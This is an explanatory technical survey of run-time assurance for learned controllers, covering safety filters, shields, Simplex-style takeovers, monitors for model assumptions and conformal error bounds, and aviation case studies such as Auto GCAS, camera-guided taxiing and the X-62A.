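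These are small problems, and the shields for the grid worlds, car and tank took no more than two seconds to compute. The shield's size is roughly the product of the sizes of the model and the specification, so detailed models quickly require much more computation. The proof for the tank no longer applies if water can flow out at, say, 1.5 litres per second.

### The closest safe action

When actions are continuous, a system can adjust the learner's command instead of rejecting it. A safety filter finds the safe action closest to the proposed one. The usual filters rely on control barrier functions, which Ames, Xu and colleagues developed with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

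A control barrier function h has the opposite sign to a barrier certificate, so the safe states are those with h(x) ≥ 0. Suppose the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u. In every safe state, at least one available action u must satisfy

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x)

where γ is a positive number. The left side is the rate at which h changes. Far from the edge of the safe set h may fall quickly, but the limit tightens as h shrinks, and at the edge h may not fall at all. At every moment the filter solves this problem:

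minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x)

The constraint is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that such a filter works with any proposed control signal.

For the trolley, which moves in steps, the condition becomes h(next x) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x) for every gust, with γ between 0 and 1. If h(x) = 4 − |x| and γ = 1, the filter only has to keep the next state in [−4, 4], which requires |x + u| ≤ 3. If the trolley is at x = 3 and the learner proposes u = +1, the closest allowed action is u = 0. With a smaller γ, the filter starts changing the learner's actions farther from the boundary.

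| Override at x = 3 | Action | Next position | Largest gust the trolley would survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with γ = 1 | 0 | 2 to 4 | 1 |
| Filter with γ = 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 to 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Safe controller u = −0.5x | −1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 2.5 |

The filter with γ = 1 changes the command least, but it leaves no margin if a gust exceeds the assumed limit. Fisac and colleagues considered choosing the closest safe action but chose the one that raises V fastest, because their model might be wrong.

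*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) makes this trade-off easy to adjust. The method starts from a convex invariant set, which is often easier to compute than a barrier function, and finds the factor by which the set must be scaled for its edge to pass through the current state. For the trolley's set [−4, 4], this factor is |x|/4. A single parameter determines how early the filter acts. As long as the disturbance stays within its assumed bounds, the filter keeps the plant within its limits, and a plant outside the invariant set gradually returns to it.

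A filter's constraints can also be impossible to satisfy. If the trolley is at x = 4 and gusts can reach 1, the filter needs a push of at least 1 toward the middle, but a motor limited to 0.5 can't deliver it. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that designers can use to check in advance whether such conflicts can occur in a linear plant.

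A safe plant may still never finish its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses filtered systems that come to rest in the wrong place, circle forever or drift away without limit. For example, a robot whose goal lies directly behind a pillar may stop in front of the pillar, because standing still is the safe action closest to driving forward.

### Improving the shield along with the learner

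A shield or filter that stays the same throughout training may rule out good behaviour that the learner discovers later. REVEL, the method of Anderson and colleagues, updates the shield as the learner improves. Its policy combines a neural network with a small verified program and an invariant, which shield the network in the same way as in Zhu and colleagues' method. But Zhu and colleagues built their shield only after training, whereas REVEL needs a safe program from the start, which the designer writes by hand. It then repeats three steps:

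1. Lift: train a network to imitate the current program.
2. Update: improve the network by reinforcement learning, with the program and its invariant as a shield.
3. Project: find a new program that imitates the improved policy as closely as possible and is provably safe, together with a new invariant.

Again, nobody ever has to verify the network. This matters because the verification tools of the time failed to verify any of the networks within half an hour.

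The projection step uses programs made of linear pieces and changes their coefficients gradually. It finds a box around the current coefficients in which the verifier can prove every choice safe. It then moves the coefficients toward the network's behaviour and, if they leave the box, brings them back to its edge. For the trolley, the program might start with a gain of 0.5 and a proof for gains from 0.4 to 0.6. If matching the network would require a gain of 0.7, the program moves to 0.6, and the next proof covers a new interval around that value. Repeating this step can move the coefficients far from their starting values, although each proof covers only a small range.

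REVEL roughly matched or beat DDPG on seven of the ten tasks. It beat a version with a fixed shield on four, two of them by a wide margin. In a task where a car has to follow another as closely as possible, REVEL's car closed the gap faster and braked later than the car with the fixed shield, without crashing. The cars trained with DDPG and CPO hit the car in front.

Finding new shields takes a lot of computing time. On eight of the ten tasks, it took 87% of the training time on average. The slowest task needed almost eight hours for its shields and a little over an hour for its network. The guarantees also depend on a hand-built worst-case model that stays fixed during training, and they covered only a limited period in the experiments.

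Anderson and colleagues also bound how far the learned shields fall short of the best one, and this bound gets worse as the shield intervenes more often. When the program acts, the outcome doesn't depend on the network, so the network learns nothing useful from it, as happened with the quadrotor near the floor.

### Retraining after a takeover

In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the advanced controller of a Simplex architecture is a neural network that keeps learning while the safe controller is in control. After a takeover, the network continues to propose actions, and a simulation calculates where each would have led. A reinforcement learning algorithm retrains the network on these simulated steps, with a large penalty for unrecoverable actions, meaning those after which the safe controller might not be able to keep the plant safe. The plant never executes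 the bad actions, and the decision module doesn't change, so retraining can't weaken the safety guarantee.

The network regains control either when a simulation shows that it won't trigger another takeover soon, or when the plant is far enough from the switching boundary.

One case study simulated a rover that has to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The safe controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and these takeovers gave the network about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting points, stopping each run as soon as it would have needed a takeover.

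| Outcome in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Would have needed a takeover | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training. A likely reason is that the updates concentrate on situations where the network had just made a mistake. But the obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the table doesn't show how much the rover would improve on new terrain.

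The other case study simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Phan and colleagues deliberately stopped the initial training early, to imitate a controller that doesn't suit its patient. The safe controller took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When tested without the safe controller, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs, while the retrained network never did.

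The guarantee in this system covers only low blood sugar, because the safe controller can only turn off the insulin pump. This prevents an overdose but doesn't bring down high blood sugar.

### Do learners come to depend on the override?

A learning controller may keep making mistakes if an override always prevents their consequences. This is harmless while the override works, but overrides can fail. SOTER's simulations included 34 crashes in which the safe controller started too late.

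In an extreme case, Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pendulum, replacing every unrecoverable action with a safe one and having the network learn from the replacement. They then tested the networks without the replacement from 1,000 starting points. Every run ended in an unrecoverable action, after about 15 of 500 steps on average. Networks that were penalized for their own unrecoverable actions completed all 1,000 runs. The result was the same with two learning algorithms.

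Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) examined the question more broadly in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They wanted a fair comparison because they had tried to replicate earlier studies of safe learning and found that many gave the safe method easier conditions. When they corrected for this, almost all the reported improvements disappeared.

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers, ten for each of 88 set-ups, on a pendulum and on spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions. The set-ups combined two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, with several kinds of override and five ways of using the override or a penalty in training. Some overrides switched to a safe controller and others were filters. Some used a safe set computed in advance, and others simulated the safe controller at run time. They tested each trained controller 100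 times with the override and 100 times without it.

The table gives docking results for PPO with switching overrides. A run succeeds if the spacecraft comes within 20 metres of its target at less than 0.2 m/s.

| Task | How the override judges safety | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with override | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | Simulation | No | 92% | 34% |
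| 2D docking | Simulation | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | Simulation | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Simulation | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D docking | Precomputed set | No | 85% | 83% |
| 2D docking | Precomputed set | Yes | 88% | 89% |

Controllers trained with an override therefore often, but not always, came to depend on it. Dependence also varied between controllers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On the pendulum, PPO controllers trained with an override did equally well without it, unless they had learned from the override's corrected actions.

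Success rates can hide a controller's dependence on the override, because a spacecraft can break a speed limit and still dock. Without the override, the controllers in the fifth row succeeded almost as often but broke a speed limit in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. With the penalty, the rate was about one step in 700.

Hamilton and colleagues recommend training without an override and penalising violations if unsafe exploration is acceptable, as in a simulator. If exploration must be safe, they recommend training with an override and penalising each intervention. Among the overrides, switching with a precomputed safe set worked best. They suggest that filters did less well because they correct the learner earlier and more often, so it sees less varied situations. Learning from the override's corrected actions worked badly, as it had for Phan and colleagues. With PPO and a precomputed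 set, it produced no successful 2D dockings.

They also conclude that PPO benefits more from an override than SAC does. This is less certain, because SAC succeeded in fewer than 6% of runs in every set-up of the 2D tests with a precomputed set, and the rewards had been chosen with PPO in mind. They didn't test how large the penalty should be.

Later work supports combining an override with a change to the reward. *CBF-RL* (2025) trained robot policies with a control-barrier filter, with a safety term in the reward, with both, and with neither. Policies trained with only the filter performed well while it was running but much worse without it. Policies trained with both could reach the goal without the filter. They also performed best overall when the researchers added noise to the model of the robot's motion, which is encouraging for training on machines whose dynamics are partly unknown.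 These are test results, and a guarantee would still need a bound on the model's error, like the one Fisac and colleagues estimate.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) treats reliance on the override as an advantage. Its policies choose both an action and how long to wait before the next control update, and the override provides a minimum level of safety in operation. Removing the override and its penalty together roughly doubled the deviation from the target state for a cart-pole and tripled it for a quadrotor. The test doesn't show how much each contributed.

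## How can a system notice that the assumptions of its proof have failed?

All the safety guarantees so far assume that the environment model is right and that the controller has an accurate enough estimate of the plant's state. If either assumption fails, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the machine. For example, with u = −0.5x, a gust of 4 instead of the assumed 1 takes the trolley from x = 4 to 0.5 · 4 + 4 = 6, well outside the safe states.

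A wrong position estimate can do the same. If the sensor's reading is off by e, the motor applies −0.5(x + e), and the next state is 0.5x − 0.5e + d. With gusts of up to 1, the trolley stays in [−4, 4] as long as the error is at most 2, but a larger error can take it outside. A decision module doesn't solve this, because it normally uses the same model and estimates. The system also has to check the assumptions themselves early enough to act.

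### Assumptions that sensors can check

In *Introspective Environment Modeling*, Seshia (2019) proposes that designers analyse the controller and sensors to find an assumption about the environment that is sufficient for safety, rather than try to model the whole environment. The assumption should be as weak as possible and easy to check with the available sensors. If it fails, it should do so well before the system becomes unsafe.

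In Seshia's example, a self-driving car travels at 20 m/s beside a lane of slow cars, any of which might pull out. The self-driving car needs 40 metres to stop. The natural requirement is that its distance to every object always stays above zero, but the car can't check this because it doesn't know about every object. Seshia replaces it with a requirement that covers only the objects the car's lidar detects and only the next two seconds. The replacement is valid only if the lidar detects every object that matters, which the example assumes.

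With lanes 3 metres wide and cars 2 metres wide, a slow car has to drift 1 metre sideways to cause a collision. Seshia concludes that the self-driving car is safe if the nearest slow car drifts at less than 1 m/s and the next one at less than 0.5 m/s. The other slow cars are beyond the braking distance, so the conclusion holds whatever they do. The self-driving car can check both drift speeds continually without predicting what any driver intends.

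These limits seem too generous. Seshia allows two seconds for the stop, but steady braking from 20 m/s over 40 metres takes four. A slow car drifting at 0.3 m/s would pass the check but could touch the self-driving car before that car had stopped. Such mistakes are easy to make by hand, which supports Seshia's case for deriving the assumptions with an algorithm.

For systems with finitely many states, an algorithm can find an assumption to monitor. It builds a graph of all the ways the environment can force a violation, then looks for a set of environment moves that includes at least one from every path to a violation. The assumption is that none of these moves happens. To give a human driver at least T steps of warning, the algorithm considers only moves at least T steps before a violation. It also assigns each move a penalty for interrupting the automatic controller and picks the set with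 the lowest total penalty. Seshia demonstrates the algorithm on a car that has to keep another car in view while a third may cut in. The graph becomes too large for detailed models, and the sensor model is much simpler than a real sensor.

In the trolley example, whether the alarm comes in time depends on how fast the wind can strengthen. After each step, the system can calculate the gust as the new position minus half the old one. If the wind can strengthen by at most 1 per step, the first gust above the assumed limit of 1 is at most 2, which the trolley can still withstand, so the alarm comes in time. If the wind can jump from 1 to 4, the alarm may come only when the trolley is at x = 6.

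Designers can also learn the assumption from data. *Counter-Example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior* (Chen et al., 2019) describes a method that learns a bound covering the environment's behaviour with high probability. If verification fails under this bound, the method uses the counterexamples to refine it. One of the tests used recorded human driving during a lane change.

### Checking the whole model

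*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) compares the plant's behaviour with the entire verified model. Its main example is a water tank with capacity m. The controller measures the level x at least once every ε seconds and sets the flow f, which is negative when water drains out. The model allows any flow between −1 and (m − x)/ε, so the tank can't overflow before the next decision.

Monitoring the safety limit would be useless here, because the alarm would come after the tank had overflowed. Monitoring the invariant is also too late, since the proof no longer guarantees that the safe controller works once the plant has left it. ModelPlex checks each step instead. If t is the time since the last decision, a step from x to new x fits the model when

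A system can check at run time that −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, that the new value of x equals x + f · t, that both the old and new values of x are at least 0, and that 0 ≤ t ≤ ε.

A theorem prover derives these conditions from the model. It starts from the claim that the model has a run leading from the old state to the new one. It then applies proof rules that reduce the model's loop to a single pass and replace the differential equation with its solution. The resulting conditions involve only arithmetic on measured values, so a computer can check them quickly at run time.

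Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the first state is allowed and every later step passes the check, the current state is safe. This holds because the steps together form one run of the model, and the original proof covers all such runs.

ModelPlex can generate three kinds of monitor. The table shows what each would do for a 10-litre tank that contains 9.5 litres, with one second between decisions.

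| Monitor | When it runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before the valves move | Rejects an inflow of 0.8 litres per second, because the model allows at most 0.5 |
| Prediction monitor | Before the valves move | Rejects an inflow of 0.4 if the real flow may be up to 0.2 higher, because the tank could overflow |
| Model monitor | After the next measurement | Raises an alarm if an inflow of 0.4 leads to a level of 9.95 instead of 9.9 |

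The model monitor can detect unanticipated deviations, but only after they happen. The prediction monitor acts in advance but protects only against deviations within a bound the designer chose. For example, a prediction monitor that allows for gusts of up to 2 would accept u = −0.5x everywhere in [−4, 4], but a gust of 4 would still push the trolley out of that interval.

No real tank matches its equations exactly, so a monitor for an exact model would raise alarms constantly. Mitsch and Platzer therefore include normal sensor errors and disturbances in the model before proving it safe. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extend the chain of proofs to the program that runs on the machine. They also test the resulting controller and monitors on ordinary robot hardware.

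### Errors that look normal

A model monitor can miss a sensor error that is the same at every step. Suppose the trolley is at x = 4 but its sensor always reads 3 too low, so it reads 1. The motor applies −0.5, and a gust of 1 takes the trolley to 4.5, outside the safe states. The sensor now reads 1.5, which is what the model predicts for a trolley that starts at 1 and meets a gust of 1, so the monitor raises no alarm.

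In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) determine which wrong estimates are dangerous. They study the aircraft taxiing system TaxiNet and assume that its neural network can output any estimate of position and heading. An algorithm then works backwards from the unsafe states of the controller and aircraft to find which sequences of estimates keep the plane safe.

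Many wrong reports are harmless. In the coarsest version of the model, position and heading each have three possible values, so there are nine possible reports. When the plane is far to the right and pointing right, three of the nine are safe because they all make the controller turn left.

The true position isn't available while the plane is taxiing, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also derive a monitor that uses only the network's outputs. It is small, with 7 states for the coarsest model and 301 for a model with 101 position intervals. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the network is, but the monitor has to use the plane's starting point and steering commands to infer its possible positions. The motion model includes no disturbances, so a crosswind or a slipping tyre could invalidate the guarantee.

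The monitor is also so strict that any sufficiently long taxi run would almost certainly trigger an alarm. Păsăreanu and colleagues used error rates measured on 11,108 images to calculate how likely the network is to violate the assumption. This probability approaches 1 as runs get longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

### Learning a monitor from simulated failures

If nobody can write down the conditions under which a network works, a program can learn them from simulations. Torfah and colleagues did this for TaxiNet with the VerifAI toolkit. They prepare the training data in three steps:

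1. Keep only information that will be available and reliable in operation, such as the weather and time of day. They leave out the camera image and the network's output, because these are what the monitor is supposed to check.
2. Cut each run into short segments and label each segment by what happens afterwards. For TaxiNet, a segment counts as safe if the plane meets the requirement in at least 8 of 10 time steps, starting 5 steps after the segment ends. The gap gives the safe controller time to act.
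3. Resolve contradictions, where identical segments have different labels. A cautious designer labels all of them unsafe.

An algorithm used 500 simulated runs to learn a decision tree that predicts whether a segment is safe. The first tree used the weather, the time of day and the plane's starting position. It raised alarms mainly in clear weather between noon and 6 p.m., which matches the problem with shadows Fremont and colleagues had found. But in many runs, the plane still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where black skid marks covered the centreline. Torfah and colleagues then added information about skid marks and used segments of 10 time steps. The new tree raised an alarm after 10 steps on skid marks, and a program imitating a human pilot steered the plane back to the centre. TaxiNet regained control after the plane passed the marks.

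The designer has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable. Suppose a missed danger counts as much as w false alarms. The weighted total of errors is lowest if the tree raises an alarm whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/(1 + w). With w = 1, the threshold is 50%, and with w = 9 it is 10%. Torfah and colleagues chose weights that produced more false alarms but fewer missed cases of the plane leaving the runway. They give no rates for either error, so it's hard to judge how good the trade-off was. They also warn that people tend to ignore a monitor that raises too many alarms.

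The tree comes with no proof, and at best with a statistical guarantee that it will usually be right in conditions distributed like the simulated ones. The first tree also shows that a monitor can't respond to a danger that its inputs don't describe.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that differ from the data a network was trained on. The network's own confidence is a poor guide because it can be high even when the network is wrong. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes a monitor that compares the network's current behaviour with its recorded behaviour on earlier data. The designer groups similar records into boxes and marks each box according to whether the network's decisions there were right or wrong. In operation, the monitor accepts a decision if the network's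 behaviour falls in a box marked right and rejects it if the box is marked wrong.

This approach doesn't require a list of possible dangers, so it can react to something that no simulation included. But unusual inputs aren't necessarily dangerous. The detector may flag an aircraft in new colours that the network still locates correctly, and it may miss a small error on a familiar-looking image, which can matter a great deal if the plane is near the runway's edge. It also doesn't give the size of the error, which a controller needs to know to leave enough room.

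### Turning past errors into a bound

Conformal prediction provides such a bound. The designer collects cases with known true answers, measures the error in each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. With K past errors and an allowed failure probability δ, the bound is the error at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, in the sorted list. With 99 errors and δ = 0.05, this is position 100 · 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error.

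The proof requires only that the new case be exchangeable with the old ones, whatever the network or the distribution of its errors. Exchangeable means that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is within the bound if its rank is 95 or lower, which has a probability of 95%. Ties can only raise this probability.

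Suppose the trolley's past position errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the 95th smallest is about 0.95. The trolley can tolerate errors of up to 2, so its next step is safe with a probability of at least 95%. That is low for a safety-critical machine, and a higher probability requires more data. K past errors can support a failure probability no smaller than 1/(K + 1), so a bound that fails at most once in a million cases requires 999,999 past errors.

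A 5% risk at every step also adds up over a run. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) avoid this by treating each whole run as one case. Their robot predicts where the people or vehicles around it will go, and they score each past run by its largest scaled prediction error for any person or vehicle at any time. The resulting error bound holds for an entire new run with the chosen probability, and the robot plans a path that avoids every position where the bound allows a person or vehicle to be.

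*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a proof-of-concept monitor meant to warn test pilots before a manoeuvre becomes unsafe. The monitor combines a prediction model, a comparison with similar past cases, and conformal prediction.

### When the new cases are different

Conformal prediction can fail under the changes that a monitor should detect. If fog triples all the trolley's position errors, they range from 0 to 3, and only about 32% are within the old bound of 0.95. The bound doesn't change, because it depends only on the old errors. Some of the new errors are larger than 2, so the trolley can leave the safe states without any alarm.

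One remedy is to enlarge the bound in advance. Suppose the change in conditions alters the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points. The 98th smallest of 99 errors covers at least 98% of cases under the old conditions, and therefore at least 95% under the new ones. Rahaman and colleagues use a more general version by Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), which also allows every error to grow by a limited amount. But these methods require a limit on the change. With 99 errors, the calculation above can guarantee 95% coverage only for changes of up to 4 percentage points, whereas the fog lowers the probability of an error below 1 from 100% to 33%.

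Adaptive methods instead adjust the bound as new errors come in. Rahaman and colleagues object that this guarantees the right coverage only on average over time, so the bound may be wrong when it matters. The system also has to learn the true answer soon after each prediction. This is easy when it predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, but a system that misjudges the plane's position from camera images may never receive a correction.

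Rahaman and colleagues' method generates new calibration data to match the current conditions. It assumes the system can measure a quantity that describes the change, such as traffic density or visibility. A diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, learns how the behaviour of the surrounding agents depends on this quantity. In operation, the system measures the current value, generates artificial runs for it and computes the bound from those runs. It then enlarges the bound to allow for differences between the artificial runs and real ones.

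In simulations with several kinds of change, this method led to fewer safety violations than an earlier one that used fixed calibration data. The guarantee still depends on how closely the artificial data match reality, which the system can't fully check while running. Measuring visibility also wouldn't reveal other kinds of change, such as drivers becoming more aggressive.

### An alarm without a safe fallback

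An alarm makes a machine safer only if a safe action is still available. Suppose the first gust of 4 hits the trolley at x = 0 and moves it to x = 4, which is still safe. The model monitor raises an alarm. If the motor is strong enough to apply u = −x, the next state is d, so the trolley remains in [−4, 4] as long as gusts don't exceed 4. But if the motor's force is limited to 2, which was enough for u = −0.5x, another gust of 4 takes the trolley to 4 − 2 + 4 = 6, which is unsafe. The alarm was correct and came before the accident, but no controller using that motor could have guaranteed safety.

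Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge this limit. Their fallback is provably safe only if the plant's deviation from the model is bounded. Otherwise, the monitor can still trigger the fallback as soon as it detects a deviation, but this is only a best effort to reduce the harm. Seshia suggests switching to a mode with a weaker requirement, such as avoiding collisions without having to stay in lane. The designer has to prepare that mode in advance and prove that it works under the conditions that caused the alarm. The trolley, for example, could have a brake that clamps it to the rail. The monitor would have to raise the alarm early enough for the brake to engage before the next strong gust.

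## What has been shown on aircraft?

Aviation has used run-time assurance longer than any other field, but its clearest success has been in protecting aircraft from human pilots' mistakes. There have been fewer trials with learned controllers, and most of the evidence from them is more limited.

| Case | Main controller | Evidence for the fallback | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic landing of an F-16 | Conventional | Stability proof for a linear model | Design study | A fallback with a known region of recovery |
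| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Human pilot | Flight tests | In service since 2014 | 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved |
| Camera-guided taxiing | Learned vision, conventional steering | Tests, plus a proof of the switching logic | Simulator and a small aircraft on the ground | The system intervened when the network went wrong |
| Mid-air collision avoidance | Learned planner | Tests | Boeing test aircraft | The system chose between learned and backup plans |
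| X-62A air combat | Learned | Safety pilots on board | Flown | Over 60 flights without a manual disengagement |

### A fallback for landing

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name "Simplex architecture" to work by Seto and colleagues in 1998, slightly before Sha's 2001 paper. Seto, Ferreira and Marz later designed a baseline controller (Simplex's term for the safe controller) to land an F-16 automatically. To find the states from which it provably recovers, they used the kind of ellipsoid calculation that Foo describes.

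Neither the baseline controller nor the advanced controllers it was meant to protect against used machine learning. The proof is also for a linearised model, which is accurate only near the planned landing path. The study is useful mainly as an early example of how to build a fallback controller, with a proof, for a real type of aircraft.

### Ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which stops fighter jets from flying into the ground. According to AFRL, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain database to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground below and ahead. It starts a recovery at the last instant that still avoids a collision, rolling the wings level and pulling up.

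A simplified example shows what "the last instant" means. Suppose a jet dives at 45 degrees and 200 m/s, needs one second to roll level, and can then bend its path upward at 40 m/s², about four times the acceleration of gravity. It loses 141 metres during the roll. The pull-up follows a circle with a radius of 200²/40 = 1,000 metres, so the jet loses another 1,000 · (1 − cos 45°) = 293 metres before it levels out. The system therefore has to act at least 434 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors. If it acted much earlier, it would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose, which is a normal part of their job.

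Hobbs and colleagues describe a recovery from May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another jet, was shouting at the student to recover when Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, has the highest official count of the system's saves, at 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count, after a save in July 2020, was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. AFRL also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths that occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Technicians were still maintaining the system in March 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving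 automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

The evidence for the recovery manoeuvre comes from flight tests. Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.18% per recovery. That is an excellent result for a system that acts only when the pilot has passed out or made a mistake that would otherwise be fatal.

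Auto GCAS shows, on hundreds of aircraft in daily use, that a monitor can wait until very late, take control from an unverified controller, and give it back afterwards. But none of this shows that learned control is safe. The appendix to ASTM's industry standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), treats the pilot as the "unassured function", the part that run-time assurance guards against. Pilots are licensed, have years of training, and rarely put an aircraft on course to hit the ground. A neural network could fail more often, or in ways the recovery system's designers never considered, such as repeatedly entering dives from which recovery is only just possible.

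### A network that guides an aircraft along a runway

A team from Collins Aerospace put run-time assurance around a Boeing taxiing system like TaxiNet. The neural networks in such systems are far too large for the verifiers that handle small controllers. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes one with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters.

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, lists four monitors:

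- The GPS monitor adds up velocity measurements to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline. It is the preferred monitor.
- The vision monitor finds the centreline in the camera image with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate.
- The inertial monitor adds up accelerations, and serves when neither of the others is available.
- The confidence monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data. Its result helps decide when the aircraft can resume after a temporary intervention.

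A selector picks the position estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then gives one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. It chooses based on where the aircraft is now and where it would come to rest. The "slow" command is included because stopping on a runway is itself a hazard. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the network and monitors more time to improve their estimates.

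The team synthesized two parts of the decision module, the selector and the contingency manager, from formal specifications, together with proofs that both are correct. The proofs cover only the logic, so a correct selector will still pick the wrong estimate if the vision monitor misidentifies another painted line as the centreline and reports high confidence.

To provoke failures, the team used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and used to taxi the aircraft at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and used at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report the number of runs or the false-alarm rate, so the tests show that the architecture can work but not how reliably.

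Boeing tested the system in an X-Plane simulator and on a small aircraft. DARPA, the US military research agency that funded the work, reported in *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) that during the live exercise the system detected an obstacle and steered around it, and stopped the aircraft when something obscured the camera. DARPA's programme manager said that important work remained before the technology could be used in practice, including better coverage of hazards and more robustness to changes in the environment.

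### From taxiing to avoiding other aircraft

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later demonstration on a Boeing test aircraft. An aeroplane can't stop in the air as it can on the ground, so the fallback was a second planner. When another aircraft came too close, a neural network and the backup planner each generated an avoidance route. The assurance system predicted the paths of both aircraft, checked whether they would stay far enough apart, and selected a route. The scenarios included a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network.

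Liu, Cofer and Osipychev also analysed the network with Marabou, a verifier for neural networks. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another that is dangerously close and flying in the same direction, but found that it fails to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. This is a good argument for having the backup planner, and for analysing the network even when there is one.

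*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used small drones in place of more expensive spacecraft to demonstrate neural controllers for spacecraft inspection, with run-time assurance to keep them safe.

### Learned agents in a fighter

The X-62A is a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental control software. It was built to imitate other aircraft in flight, so it already had a way to disconnect such software. Its computers return control to a safety pilot if the software exceeds preset limits, and the pilot can also disconnect the software by hand.

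The most recent account of its flights with learned agents is MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack*. MiGFlug sells rides in fighter jets, so its article is weaker evidence than a test report would be. The article reports over 60 test flights from December 2022 to early 2026. In September 2023, an agent flew a mock dogfight against a human pilot in another F-16, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 mph. In early 2026, an agent evaded a simulated surface-to-air missile, although the article's title calls the attack real.

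MiGFlug reports that the safety pilots never had to use the manual disengage switch. This is impressive given the manoeuvres involved, but 60 flights are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if they were all independent and used the same software, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 5% per flight. The agents also changed between flights, which makes the evidence weaker still. The fallback was an expert human watching for trouble, so the flights provide evidence about the agents' skill but little about automatic protection.

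### What standards and regulators accept

Ordinary aviation software must do what its requirements specify and nothing else. Under DO-178C, the main software standard, developers trace the code to the requirements and check that their tests run all of it. Cofer explains that neither method works for neural networks. A weight doesn't correspond to any requirement, and a handful of inputs can run every line of the program because the same few lines multiply and add all the weights.

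Testing the finished aircraft can't provide the missing evidence either. Hobbs and colleagues cite a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours in commercial aviation. By the 3/n rule, showing that an aircraft meets this limit would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure.

ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, offers another route. It describes how to put run-time assurance around any function that hasn't gone through the usual assurance process, such as a neural network or a computer from a car. The designer has to supply an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and at least one recovery function. All of these must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain that this is the level the unassured function would otherwise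 have needed.

The standard also limits where the aircraft may use the function. Let D_M be the set of conditions in which some monitor reliably detects misbehaviour, and D_R the set in which some recovery function keeps the aircraft safe. The permitted set is

D_M ∩ D_R

For example, if the monitor works between 80 and 140 knots and the backup autopilot between 60 and 120, the aircraft may use the learned function only between 80 and 120 knots.

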